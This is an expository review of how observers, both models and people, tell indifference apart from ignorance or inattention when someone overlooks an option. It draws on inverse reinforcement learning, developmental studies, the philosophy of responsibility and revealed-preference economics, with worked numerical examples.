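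Viano and colleagues also propose training the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control for a fraction of the time and makes the worst possible move. In the example, setting that fraction to 10% removes the loss. This remedy protects the learner but doesn't explain the expert's behaviour, so an observer who used it still wouldn't know whether the expert entered the bad state by accident or by choice.

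### Do people make the same inference?

Rane and colleagues showed the walkers' paths to 100 people. For each walker, participants answered two true-or-false questions, one on whether the walker realised people could go through the gaps and one on whether she preferred pink to yellow.

When the walker used the gaps, 99% of participants correctly identified a preference for pink and 98% a preference for yellow. When she ignored them, 98% correctly identified a preference for yellow, but only 70% identified a preference for pink. The walker in this last case had gone to yellow twice and pink once. Still, 70% is far more than the 50% expected from guessing.

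The joint model's inferences about rewards had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.76 for the reward-only model. Each correlation comes from just four data points, one for each walker, so the 95% interval around 0.97 runs from about 0.13 to almost 1. The difference between the two correlations is therefore weak evidence that the joint model matches people better. The reward-only model's failure on the hardest case is better evidence, because it gave a high probability to an answer that most people rejected, although that case is only one walker in one set of mazes.

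The instructions also gave participants the main assumptions of the joint model before they saw any paths. They explained that the gaps can be hard to see, that people may or may not be paying attention to them, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't. They also said that everyone goes to the preferred goal if it seems accessible. The study shows that most people can reason with these assumptions, but not that they would think of them without prompting. Even with this help, 30% got the hardest case wrong, perhaps because they counted visits.

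### Ignorance and inattention in the same category

The walker who "does not understand" the gaps could be ignorant or inattentive. Rane and colleagues describe her in some places as not knowing that people can walk through the gaps, and in others as not paying attention to them. In their model both cases have the same $\tilde{T}$, a maze of solid blocks, and so lead to the same path. An observer can use the model to infer that she planned without the gaps, but not why.

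The reason an agent ignores an option matters because inattention can be evidence of low value, as it was for the coffee stall, while ignorance usually isn't. Under the omission rule used earlier, if Alice knows about a gap, she overlooks it half the time when she values reaching the bakery 1 point more than the restaurant, and 5% of the time when she values it 4 points more.

Suppose she misses the gap in two enclosed mazes, and her attention varies independently between them. The chance of this is 0.25 with the mild preference and 0.002 with the strong one. An observer who is sure she knows about the gaps should therefore conclude that her preference is probably mild, while one who thinks she may not know about them should conclude that she probably doesn't.

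The prior $P(R, \tilde{T})$ could include this link between rewards and construals, since it gives a probability to each combination. To distinguish ignorance from inattention, it would also need a variable for what the agent knows, separate from what the agent planned with. A model in *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* partly addresses this by inferring what someone is currently thinking about, and its predictions match people's judgements across six experiments.

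### Estimating habits of attention

Alice's observer asks whether she left out one particular thing. Banerjee and colleagues ask what an agent tends to leave out in general, which they call attention-aware inverse planning. They start from value-guided construal and give the agent biases towards or against certain kinds of object. The probability that the agent chooses construal $C$ in state $s$ is

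$$P_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto e^{\text{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)}, \qquad H_\lambda(s,C) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)$$

VOR is the value of representation, and $\phi_i$ measures some feature of the construal, such as how many ice patches it contains. The weight $\lambda_i$ gives the strength of the bias. A negative weight on ice means the agent tends to leave ice out.

They illustrate the rule with the driver on the icy grid. With a weight of −10 on ice, the driver leaves the first ice patch out of the construal but includes the second, which matters more to the plan. With a weight of −100, the driver leaves out both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

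The observer sees the driving but not the construal. To find the probability of a trip, the observer works out how likely it would be under each possible construal, then averages these figures according to how likely the driver is to choose each one:

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the policy of a driver who plans with $C$, and $s_1$ is the state at the start of the trip, when the driver picks a construal. The observer then looks for the weights that make all the observed trips most probable.

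Suppose a road has one patch of ice. A driver crosses it on 10% of trips when she has the ice in mind, and on 90% when she leaves it out of her plan. If an observer sees the driver cross it on 74% of all trips, the driver must be leaving it out on 80% of them, because $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If leaving it out loses her 4 points on average, the earlier omission rule gives a bias against ice of about 4.4.

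### Why the most dangerous blind spots are the hardest to find

To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with its own weights, from −50 to 50, for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made five trips through each of 25 road layouts, and the researchers estimated its three weights together from all 125 trips.

The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true weights, but those for parked cars were much less accurate. This follows from the rewards. If a parked car is directly in the way, a driver who leaves it out of the construal loses 100 points instead of gaining 100, a difference of about 200. The mental effort of including the car subtracts 1 point, so even for a driver with a weight of −50, the balance favours including it by about 149 points. Drivers with weights of −50 and 50 would both steer round the car, so the observer couldn't tell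 them apart.

Hitting a cone loses the driver only 10 points. A weight of −20 outweighs that, so the driver hits the cone and the observer learns something about the bias.

An observer can therefore learn about a bias only when it changes what the agent does. The estimates are weakest for the objects that are most dangerous to overlook, although under this model drivers seldom overlook them when it matters. The result also depends on the size of the rewards, because the rule has no separate setting for how strongly attention responds to the stakes. Dividing every reward by 20 would make these drivers overlook parked cars far more often.

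### Could unusual rewards explain the same driving?

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce an inattentive driver's behaviour by giving the driver unusual rewards. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a bias against noticing ice, and started the standard method from the driver's true rewards. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of random error.

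Even the best fit was poor. The simulated inattentive driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The attention-aware model fitted the trips much better.

The researchers chose this road layout to show that the standard method can fail, so the example doesn't show how often the method fails. They also allowed only a few kinds of extra reward. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action in each state to the logarithm of how often the agent takes that action there. These rewards would reproduce how often the inattentive driver crosses each patch.

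But such a reward function wouldn't help the observer predict what the driver does on another road. It would reward her for steering over certain squares, so she would keep steering over them even if the ice moved. If she instead had a bias against noticing ice, she would drive straight on wherever the ice was. The observer can therefore compare the two explanations by watching her on a second road, even if both fit the first equally well.

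### Scenes from real traffic

The driving grid is small enough for a computer to work out every construal and plan exactly. To test the method in a more realistic setting, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. They chose scenes in which one car had to interact closely with others, such as when merging onto a highway or changing lanes.

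A neural network already trained to drive in a simulator controlled that car, while the others followed their recorded paths. To simulate inattention, the researchers hid vehicles from the network. In one highway scene, the network steered around a slower car when all the traffic was visible, and did almost the same when only the slower car was visible. When only a car behind was visible, it drove straight ahead and crashed.

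Using one trained network avoided a great deal of computation, because the researchers didn't have to train a new driver for each construal. They still had to run each construal 40 times to estimate how well it worked, which took about an hour for 166 construals.

They then simulated 215 drivers with different biases, which depended on whether other vehicles were in the direction the driver was heading, travelling the same way, or getting closer. Each driver made 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving in total, and the method recovered the biases well. In a separate test with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving, the estimates improved little after about 12 minutes.

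Twelve minutes is encouraging, but the task was easier than it would be with human drivers. The simulated drivers chose construals by exactly the rule the observer assumed, and the observer was given the three biases to look for. Every construal contained just one other vehicle, so they all took the same mental effort, and the test didn't include the trade-off between a better plan and a simpler one. The traffic around the simulated drivers came from real people, but Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human decisions.

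### When the observer doesn't know the rewards

All of these tests gave the observer the driver's true rewards, so the method doesn't yet separate inattention from indifference. Suppose the observer doesn't know the rewards and sees the driver leave out the ice on 80% of trips. A bias of 4.4 would explain this if the omission loses her 4 points, but so would a bias of 1.4 if it loses her only 1 point. Under the omission rule, how often she leaves the ice out depends only on the difference between the bias and the stakes, so watching more trips on the same road would measure only that difference.

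Banerjee and colleagues name joint inference of rewards and biases as a next step. At least one earlier method of this kind exists. Rawat and Rust describe how Hoiles and colleagues applied it to YouTube comments. In their model, an agent chooses how much information to acquire about its situation, and acquiring it carries a penalty. The observer tests whether the agent's choices fit this model and estimates both its rewards and the penalty. But in August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited ability to plan.

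Rewards belong to outcomes, while a construal leaves out particular objects or effects. An observer who sees the same outcome come about in different ways can therefore start to separate the agent's rewards from what its construal leaves out.

Suppose a driver keeps sliding on ice into parked cars. If she doesn't mind hitting them, we would expect her to hit them on a dry road too whenever that is the quickest way through. If she does mind but leaves ice out of her plans, she will steer round them on a dry road. The dry road is informative for the same reason as Alice's open maze, because what the driver may have overlooked doesn't affect her choice there.

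This separates indifference from the other two explanations, but a driver who doesn't know about the ice would also steer round parked cars on a dry road. To separate ignorance from inattention, the observer can compare icy roads with different stakes. Suppose there is a way round the ice that takes no longer, that hitting a parked car has a penalty of $v$, and that crossing the ice gives a chance $k$ of hitting one. Leaving out the ice then loses her $kv$ on average. If her bias is $b$, the omission rule becomes

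$$\ln\frac{P(\text{omit})}{1 - P(\text{omit})} = 1 + b - kv$$

If she leaves the ice out 88% of the time when $k$ is 0.05 and 27% of the time when $k$ is 0.2, the left side falls from 2 to −1. A fall of 3 when $k$ rises by 0.15 means that $v$ is 20, and substituting this into the equation gives a bias of 2. Separating the value from the bias takes two roads with different stakes. A driver who doesn't know about the ice would cross just as often on both roads.

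| Explanation | Does she cross the ice less often when a collision is more likely? | Does she steer round parked cars on a dry road? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the ice | No | Yes |
| Inattention to the ice | Yes, if her attention follows the stakes | Yes |
| Indifference to hitting parked cars | No | No |

This pattern relies on several assumptions. A driver with a strong enough habit of ignoring ice would cross it whatever the stakes, so she would look ignorant. She also needs some sense of the danger before she decides whether to think about the ice, which is a general difficulty for value-guided construal. Finally, the calculation assumes the observer knows how closely her attention follows the stakes. Otherwise, the observer can learn only $v$ multiplied by this closeness from the two icy roads, and would have to estimate $v$ from her driving on dry roads.

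If the detour around the ice is long, she may have thought about the ice and decided to risk it. A driver who weighs the risk also crosses less often when a collision becomes more likely, but she should mostly cross only when the detour would be worse than the expected loss from crossing. If her driving on dry roads shows that she would go far out of her way to avoid a collision, yet she crosses dangerous ice to save a few seconds, inattention is the better explanation.

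Clustered mistakes are another possible sign that an agent left something out of its plan. Suppose a road has two patches of ice, and the driver has ice in mind on half her trips. With the crossing rates used earlier, 90% without ice in mind and 10% with it, she crosses both patches on 41% of trips, neither on 41%, and just one on 18%. A driver who always considers the ice and has no strong preference might also cross each patch half the time, but if she decides separately at each patch, she crosses just one on 50% of trips. Clustering isn't conclusive, since a driver who is in a hurry on some days would show it too.

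An observer can also look for changes that affect attention but not value. Suppose a commuter stops at a coffee stall beside a dangerous crossing but walks past an identical stall among parked cars, and both require the same detour. Her taste for coffee can't explain the difference, but attention spilling over from the crossing to the stall can. Merker and colleagues use a similar idea when they direct a person's attention between demonstrations and assume that the person's attention weights change while their rewards stay the same.

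### Where the assumptions may fail

Watching an agent in varied situations helps only if the observer's model allows for the kind of mistake the agent makes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when a learner watches a slightly mistaken expert under varied conditions. The analysis assumes that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour under all the conditions. The learner then converges to that function instead of the true one, and more demonstrations do not remove the error.

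The walker who prefers pink and ignores the gaps doesn't satisfy even this assumption. If the observer assumes that she uses the gaps, no single preference explains why she goes to pink once and yellow twice, unless some choice was a slip. This inconsistency can help the observer detect that she overlooked the gaps, but an observer who doesn't consider that possibility will treat it as noise.

The model built by Banerjee and colleagues also assumes that a driver keeps one construal for the whole trip. Real drivers notice things on the way. In the Just in Time model of Chen and colleagues, for example, a driver could leave out the ice at the start and include it by the time she reaches it. The observer would then have to consider every possible sequence of construals. With 128 possible construals and ten steps, there are more than $10^{21}$ sequences. If each construal depends only on the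 previous one and the current situation, standard methods can add up the probabilities of all the sequences in about 160,000 operations. It is harder to know how people's construals change, and a wrong assumption about this could make it look as if their values had changed.

The closest newer work that uses human decisions models foresight rather than attention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods assume people plan indefinitely far ahead. Their model infers a person's rewards while letting the planning depth vary with the situation. They tested it on people crossing a road on foot and overtaking on a highway. On held-out data, the model's top-rated action matched what people did 65% of the time for crossing and 72% for overtaking, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard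 method.

The estimates of planning depth also correlated with how anxious and impulsive people said they were, so the estimates probably reflect something real about the participants. But different combinations of rewards and planning depth can predict the same actions, so better predictions don't show that the inferred rewards are right.

An agent might also ignore something it knows and cares about because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. A driver who plans three seconds ahead will miss any hazard five seconds away, whether ice, a cone or a parked car, but will start to avoid it once it is close. If she instead leaves ice out of her construal, she will notice the cone and the parked car at any distance but may still drive onto ice right in front of her.

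## How do people judge someone who overlooks an option?

In the maze study, participants knew from the instructions that the gaps were easy to miss. An ordinary observer gets no such hint and has to think of ignorance or inattention as an explanation before weighing either against indifference.

### A toy the actor cannot see

Infants can't say what they think an actor wants, so researchers measure how long infants look at her actions. In a typical study, an actor reaches several times for a ball and ignores a bear beside it, then reaches for the bear. If infants look longer at this than at another reach for the ball, researchers conclude that the infants expected her to reach for the ball again.

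In *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months* (2009), Luo and Johnson found that six-month-olds took an actor's repeated reaches for one object as a sign of preference when she could see both objects, but not when a large screen hid the second object from her or she sat with her back to it. Luo and Baillargeon had reported the same pattern at twelve and a half months in *Do 12.5-month-old infants consider what objects others can see when interpreting their actions?* (2007).

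An ideal observer would do the same. Suppose an actor who can see both the ball and the bear takes her favourite 90% of the time. After she reaches for the ball four times, a preference for the ball is about 6,600 times as likely as a preference for the bear, if the two were equally likely beforehand. If she can't see the bear, she will reach for the ball whichever toy she prefers, so the observer learns nothing about her preference even from forty reaches.

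Later studies make the infant results look less secure. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) combined data from many laboratories to test whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows something. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Looking ahead to an action is a different measure from looking longer at a surprising one, and the toddlers may have understood more than the task showed. But they were at least a year older than Luo and Johnson's infants.

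The evidence that toddlers understand false beliefs is weaker still. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce earlier findings with 18-month-olds, who seemed to have no clear expectation about what a mistaken agent would do. The researchers suggest children this age may notice that someone doesn't know something without consistently representing what that person believes instead.

### Seeing something without seeing it the same way

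An actor may have an object in full view but see it differently from the observer. In *Do toddlers reason about other people’s experiences of objects?*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) tested whether toddlers of 14 and 15 months take this into account.

One of their experiments tested only whether toddlers could work out what someone else could see. An actor sat facing the toddler with two pictures of faces on the floor between them. Screens hid one picture from him and the other from the toddler. For some of the 32 toddlers, he always pointed to the picture he could see, and for the rest he pointed over the screen to the one he couldn't. He then moved to the toddler's side of the room, where both could see the same picture. The toddlers looked for about 21 seconds when he broke his habit of pointing to a picture he could see, or to one he couldn't, and for 17 seconds when he kept to it.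 They had apparently kept track of what he could see, even when it differed from what they could see.

In a companion experiment, both pictures were in full view, but the face that was upright for the actor was upside down for the toddler. The 20 toddlers looked longer when the actor kept to his earlier habit from his own viewpoint. If he had been reaching for faces that were upright to him, the toddlers seemed to think he liked upside-down faces, because those faces looked upside down to them.

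The researchers then tried to make the task easier. In one version, the actor turned the pictures round while the toddlers watched. Another used a drawing that looks like a duck from one direction and a rabbit from another. In a live version, the toddlers moved to sit behind the actor. Across seven experiments with 206 toddlers, the researchers found no evidence that toddlers interpreted the actor's choice through his own experience of the pictures. They also showed some of the same scenes, with the faces and with the duck-rabbit drawing, to 35 four- and five-year-olds, who correctly worked out which pictures the actor wanted.

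None of these experiments tested inattention, because the actor looked at the pictures before acting. But they show that it is easier to work out what someone can see than what they make of it. If a commuter is facing the coffee stall, an observer needs more than her line of sight to tell that she is thinking about her train.

### Children and uninformed choosers

By the age of four or five, children take into account that people may not yet know what they like. *Beliefs about desires*, by Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, reports a set of experiments in which puppets tasted rambutans. Two puppets always chose the same fruit, so their choices alone couldn't show which of them knew how it tasted.

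| What the experimenter told the children | What the children had to work out | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One puppet knew how the fruits tasted and the other did not | Which puppet said "yum" and which said "yuck" | 16 of 16 |
| One puppet knew how the fruits tasted and the other did not | Which puppet changed its mind after a bite | 15 of 16 |
| One puppet said "yum" and the other said "yuck" | Which puppet had not known how the fruit tasted | 24 of 32, over two rounds |
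| One puppet kept its fruit and the other switched | Which puppet had not known how the fruit tasted | 13 of 16 |

Children did best when they knew who was ignorant and had to predict the outcome. Someone who sees an agent ignore an option usually has to do the reverse and infer what the agent knew from its actions. The children found this harder, though most still answered correctly.

Children could have given many of the same answers by using a simpler rule, that people who don't know things make mistakes. The second experiment makes this less likely, since a puppet could change its mind without having disliked its first choice. In *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017) reported seven experiments, which added choices where the puppets could be ignorant of costs as well as rewards. They concluded that simpler accounts couldn't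 explain the children's answers.

### When the other option was hard to get

Children also consider whether a person could easily have chosen something else. Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, told children stories in which someone took a worse toy instead of a better one. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to think the person preferred the worse toy if she took it than if she took neither toy. They avoided this conclusion when something constrained her choice.

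*Not So Innocent*, by Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, describes how children judged two agents who both refused to help. The children preferred the more competent agent but thought the less competent one was nicer. Their judgement of niceness makes sense if helping is harder for the less competent agent. Someone who refuses when helping takes 1 unit of effort must value helping at less than 1, but someone for whom it takes 5 units might value it at 4 and still refuse.

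Children sometimes overlook the constraint, though. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, 246 children aged five to ten judged choices that fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll. Most inferred a preference even when the person had only one option. This may partly reflect what the children already believed. A child who thinks that girls like dolls can reasonably say that a girl likes her doll, even if she had no other toy. But it would be a mistake for the child to become more confident after seeing her play with it, because she would have made that choice whatever she liked.

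A constraint that never changes may also be easy to overlook. In *The Role of Alternatives in Children’s Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, some of the 133 children, aged 5 to 12, first saw people who could choose freely, while others saw only people whose choices were constrained. Related work by Amemiya and colleagues found that children were more sensitive to constraints if they had first seen situations with more choice. Similarly, an observer who has only seen commuters in a hurry might overlook their lack of time and decide that nobody on that street likes coffee.

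### Which belief explains the action?

To explain why someone overlooked an option, adults have to pick out the relevant belief from the many that person holds. A commuter who walks past free coffee may believe that it is Tuesday, that the station is ahead of her and that the stall charges for its coffee, but only the last belief explains why she didn't stop.

In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player collecting keys to reach a treasure chest. Some keys were inside boxes, so the player had to guess where they were, and often guessed wrong. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural it would be to say them.

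The researchers compared these rankings with three measures. Accuracy is the probability that the player held the belief, given what the player had done. Informativity is how much the statement would teach a listener who could see the boxes but hadn't drawn any conclusions from the player's moves. Causal relevance measures how much the belief contributed to the action:

$$\text{Causal} = \big[(1-N)\,C_{\text{nec}}\big]^{\alpha_1}\,\big[N\,C_{\text{suf}}\big]^{\alpha_2}$$

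$N$ is how likely the player was to hold the belief before making the moves in question. $C_{\text{nec}}$ is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief, and $C_{\text{suf}}$ is the probability that the player would have acted the same way with it. The exponents set how much each part counts. A belief that the player was certain to hold gets a score of zero because $1-N$ is zero.

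To apply this to the commuter, we use the numbers from the earlier coffee example and set both exponents to 1. The chance that she doesn't know the coffee is free is 0.3, and in that case she always walks on. If she wants coffee, she would stop with probability 0.953 if she knew it was free. The score for "she didn't know it was free" is then $0.7 \times 0.953 \times 0.3 \times 1 \approx 0.20$. If she doesn't want coffee, she would stop with probability only 0.269 even if she knew, and the score falls to 0.06.

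So her not knowing the coffee was free is a good explanation for why she walked past only if she would probably have stopped had she known. Saying "she didn't know it was free" therefore usually implies that she would have wanted the coffee. If she can't stand coffee, the statement may still be true, but it is an odd explanation for why she walked past.

In the experiment, causal relevance correlated with people's average rankings at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68. The researchers chose the exponents and weights to best match these same rankings, so the correlations would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. The measures also overlapped a good deal, since a belief that caused an action is often both likely and informative.

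The model failed to match people's judgments in one scenario relevant to inattention, where the player walked to box 3 although box 2 was closer. The model gave a low score to the statement that the player thought the red key was in box 2 or 3, because a good planner with that belief would have checked the nearer box first. People ranked the statement higher. They may have read it differently, or they may have accepted that a player can pass a better option without having a false belief about it.

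Participants always knew that the player wanted the treasure. The experiment therefore shows how people decide what someone believes when they already know what she wants, but not how they choose between "she didn't know" and "she didn't care".

### What a pause can reveal

A commuter who slows down beside the stall and then walks on has probably considered stopping. People are good at interpreting such pauses if they have some idea of how much there is to think about.

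In *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues studied this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks out of the way so that a red car can leave a grid. Participants watched a still puzzle until the words "Got it!" appeared and the solution played. They knew that a character called Alex had been solving the puzzle mentally but sometimes daydreamed, and they judged how much of that time Alex had spent daydreaming.

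The researchers' model makes the same judgement in four steps:

1. A simulated solver works through the puzzle many times. It breaks the problem into smaller goals and tries to keep the amount of thinking low, but sometimes follows a false lead.
2. This gives a range for how much thinking the puzzle might require.
3. The model converts the range into seconds, allowing for differences in how fast people think.
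4. It adds the possibility of daydreaming, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the length of the pause to how Alex probably spent it.

If a puzzle usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, a 40-second pause suggests that Alex daydreamed for at least half of it. The same pause gives no reason to suspect daydreaming if the puzzle usually takes 30 to 60 seconds.

All but 6 of the 300 participants said they had tried to solve at least some of the puzzles themselves. This could have biased their judgements, because a fast solver might expect Alex to be fast too and so mistake slow thinking for daydreaming. To check, the researchers timed the participants on other puzzles. In the simplest analysis, their speed was almost unrelated to how much daydreaming they saw in Alex (correlation 0.02, 95% interval −0.12 to 0.16).

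That analysis used only 202 people. It excluded 88 others who hadn't solved all four of the easiest puzzles and 10 who had been unusually slow, so it gives little evidence about the observers who find such puzzles hardest. A second analysis, which adjusted for the difficulty of each puzzle and included more people, found a correlation of 0.04. These results make a large bias unlikely, though the analyses could have missed a small one.

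When someone ignores an option, a pause helps an observer distinguish indifference from ignorance and inattention. Suppose the commuter pauses near the stall 60% of the time when she considers it, whether or not she wants coffee, and 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, when she doesn't consider it. If the other numbers are the same as in the earlier example, the observer concludes the following.

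| What the observer sees | Probability that she considered the stall | Probability that she values coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She walks on, and the observer can't tell whether she paused | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| She pauses and walks on | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| She walks on without pausing | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A commuter who walks past the coffee without pausing gives an observer less reason to think she dislikes coffee than one who hesitates and then leaves. If people take her brisk walk as a sign of contempt for the coffee, they have the inference backwards. But the lack of a pause doesn't show whether she was ignorant or inattentive, because in either case she had nothing to think about.

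### Being forgotten

In *On Being Forgotten*, Ray and colleagues (2019) used diaries and experiments to study how people react when someone forgets them or something about them. People took it as a sign that they mattered less to the person who forgot. They often made excuses for that person but still felt less important.

An ideal observer would also somewhat lower their estimate of the probability that a person cares, even if the person had a good excuse for forgetting. Suppose you are 90% sure that a friend cares about you. A friend who cares forgets your birthday 5% of the time, and one who doesn't care forgets it 50% of the time. If your friend forgets, the probability that she cares falls to 47%. But suppose you know she was moving house that week, when a friend who cares would forget 40% of the time and one who doesn't would forget 70% of the time. Then the probability falls only to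 84%.

It can therefore be reasonable to feel a little less important even after hearing a good excuse. It would be a mistake to learn that she was moving house and still react as though it had been an ordinary week. Ray and colleagues found which way people's estimates move, but we can't say that people read too much into forgetting without also knowing how much the people who forgot cared.

### Does failing to notice show what someone values?

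The philosopher Angela Smith argues that overlooking something often reflects what a person cares about. Her paper *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) begins with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She hadn't decided to forget it, and no choice led to the lapse, but she still thought she owed her friend an apology.

Smith argues that what we notice depends on what we judge important. If you value a friend, you should tend to notice things that affect her, and failing to notice them is some evidence that you value her less than you might claim. Smith concludes that we can be answerable for a failure to notice even though we didn't choose it, because it can reflect our judgement of what matters.

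This resembles the idea that attention increases with the stakes, which is why the earlier calculations treated an omission as evidence of low value. Smith's claim goes further because she also asks what we can fairly hold someone responsible for, not just what we can infer. An observer could agree that forgetting is evidence of not caring and still think it unfair to blame someone for forgetting.

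Opponents reply that attention often lapses for reasons unrelated to care. Tiredness, interruptions and a change of routine can make people forget things they care deeply about. *Responsibility for Forgetting* (Murray and colleagues, 2019) tested how ordinary people judge such cases. Participants held people responsible for some of the consequences of forgetting. Their judgements depended on how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not on how much the person had shown they cared about the task.

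The effect of stress fits the ideal inference, because a lapse under stress is weaker evidence of what someone values. The result for care is harder to reconcile with Smith's account. If participants blamed forgetters only because forgetting reveals a lack of care, clear signs of care should have made them more lenient. They may instead have thought that people have a duty to keep track of certain things, no matter how much they care about them.

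Smith is arguing about when it is appropriate to hold someone responsible, not predicting what people will say, so the finding doesn't refute her. She can also accept that many lapses express nothing, because she treats a failure to notice as only some indication of a person's values. The dispute then depends on how often people who care forget anyway. In the birthday example, the result was 0.47 or 0.84 depending on that rate, and an observer who doesn't know the rate can't tell how much to infer from one forgotten birthday.

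### Ignorance that someone could have avoided

Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, give the example of someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it. This was cruel if she knew about the lunch, but an honest mistake if she believed the bag was empty. She could also have looked inside first, so it matters why she didn't.

People treat ignorance as a weaker excuse when the agent could have known better, as the title of Kirfel and colleagues' (2023) paper, *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, suggests. *Why Blame the Ostrich?* (Kirfel and Hannikainen, 2022) considers wilful ignorance, in which someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out.

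A short calculation shows why the possibility of checking matters. Suppose that looking in the bag subtracts $c$ from her total, that she thinks there is a lunch inside with probability $p$, and that she would put the bag back if she found one. If $v$ is how much she minds throwing away someone's lunch, looking is worthwhile when $pv > c$. If she thinks about looking and decides not to, then

$$v < \frac{c}{p}$$

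Suppose looking lowers her utility by only 0.1. If the bag is heavy enough that she puts the chance of a lunch inside at 0.5 and she still doesn't look, $v$ must be below 0.2, so she cares very little. If the bag feels empty and she puts the chance at 0.01, $v$ could be almost 10 and she still wouldn't look. Not checking is therefore strong evidence of indifference only when checking is easy and she has good reason to suspect the bag holds a lunch.

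The formula applies only if the person considered looking. A merely negligent person may never have thought of looking. If so, her mistake began with inattention, and the dispute between Smith and her critics applies to her too. An observer who assumes that every careless person weighed the risk will be far too sure that they didn't care.

Wilful ignorance doesn't always show indifference either. Someone who doesn't care about other people's lunches has no reason to avoid looking in the bag, since she could find a lunch and throw it away anyway. Someone who deliberately avoids looking may expect that finding a lunch would make her feel obliged to put the bag back. She would then care more about the lunch, or at least about her own clear conscience, than someone who looks inside and throws it away.

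## How do economists separate options a buyer never considered from options the buyer did not want?

Economists often have records of what people bought, what else was for sale and how prices changed. These records provide more evidence than seeing one person throw away one bag, and several groups have used them to work out whether buyers turned an option down or never considered it.

Traditional revealed preference theory, which economists trace to Paul Samuelson, doesn't separate options a buyer never considered from options she didn't want. If she takes tea when coffee and other drinks are also on sale, the theory implies that she prefers tea to all of them. This follows only if she compared them all. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item on it. The item she would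 like most may be on the second page.

Economists call the options a buyer weighs her consideration set. Even if she has stable preferences and always chooses the best option in that set, an observer who assumes nothing about the set can explain her purchases with any preferences, by supposing that she considered only what she bought. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's closely related result about rewards and planning flaws, the solution is to assume something about how she chooses.

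### Taking an option away

Masatlioglu and colleagues look at whether a buyer's choice changes when an option is removed. Suppose a stall sells coffee, tea and juice, and the commuter chooses as follows.

| On sale | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Coffee, tea and juice | Coffee |
| Coffee and tea | Coffee |
| Tea and juice | Tea |
| Coffee and juice | Juice |

Suppose a buyer takes coffee when she can choose coffee, tea or juice, but takes juice when the tea has sold out. If she had considered every option both times, her first choice would mean that she likes coffee best, and she would have taken it again. Losing the tea must therefore have changed what she considered. The researchers assume that losing an option she hadn't noticed can't do this, so she must have noticed the tea the first time. Since she took coffee then, she prefers coffee to tea.

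Her choices don't show how she ranks juice. She may like juice best but fail to see it when tea is available because the tea urn blocks her view. Or she may like juice least but overlook coffee when there is no tea, because the stall puts up its "hot drinks" sign only when it has both coffee and tea. Both explanations fit all four choices and rank coffee above tea.

In general, write $c(S)$ for her choice from a set of options $S$, and $S \setminus y$ for the same set without $y$. If

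$$c(S) = x \quad \text{and} \quad c(S \setminus y) \neq x$$

then she prefers $x$ to $y$. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, together with those that follow from them (if she prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, she prefers $x$ to $z$), are all that her choices can reveal about her preferences under their assumption.

The same reasoning can show that she overlooked something. Suppose she chooses juice when coffee, tea and juice are all on sale, but coffee when there is no tea, and tea when there is no coffee. Removing either hot drink changes her choice, so she prefers juice to both. She must then have overlooked the juice when only one hot drink was on sale. Perhaps the juice is at the back of the stall, and she only looks around properly when she can't decide between coffee and tea.

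Ordinary revealed preference can even reverse a buyer's true ranking. In an example based on one of theirs, a shop has two aisles with room for two cereals each, and a customer visits only the first. She likes cornflakes best, then muesli, granola and porridge. Muesli and porridge come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop puts porridge and granola in the first aisle whenever it has them, and adds cornflakes only if there is space left.

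With everything in stock, she sees porridge and granola and takes granola. When the porridge sells out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she takes the muesli. When the granola sells out too, she takes cornflakes. The first change shows that she prefers granola to porridge, and the second shows that she prefers muesli to granola, so she prefers muesli to porridge. But she never buys muesli while porridge is in stock, so an observer who assumed she considered everything would conclude that she prefers porridge.

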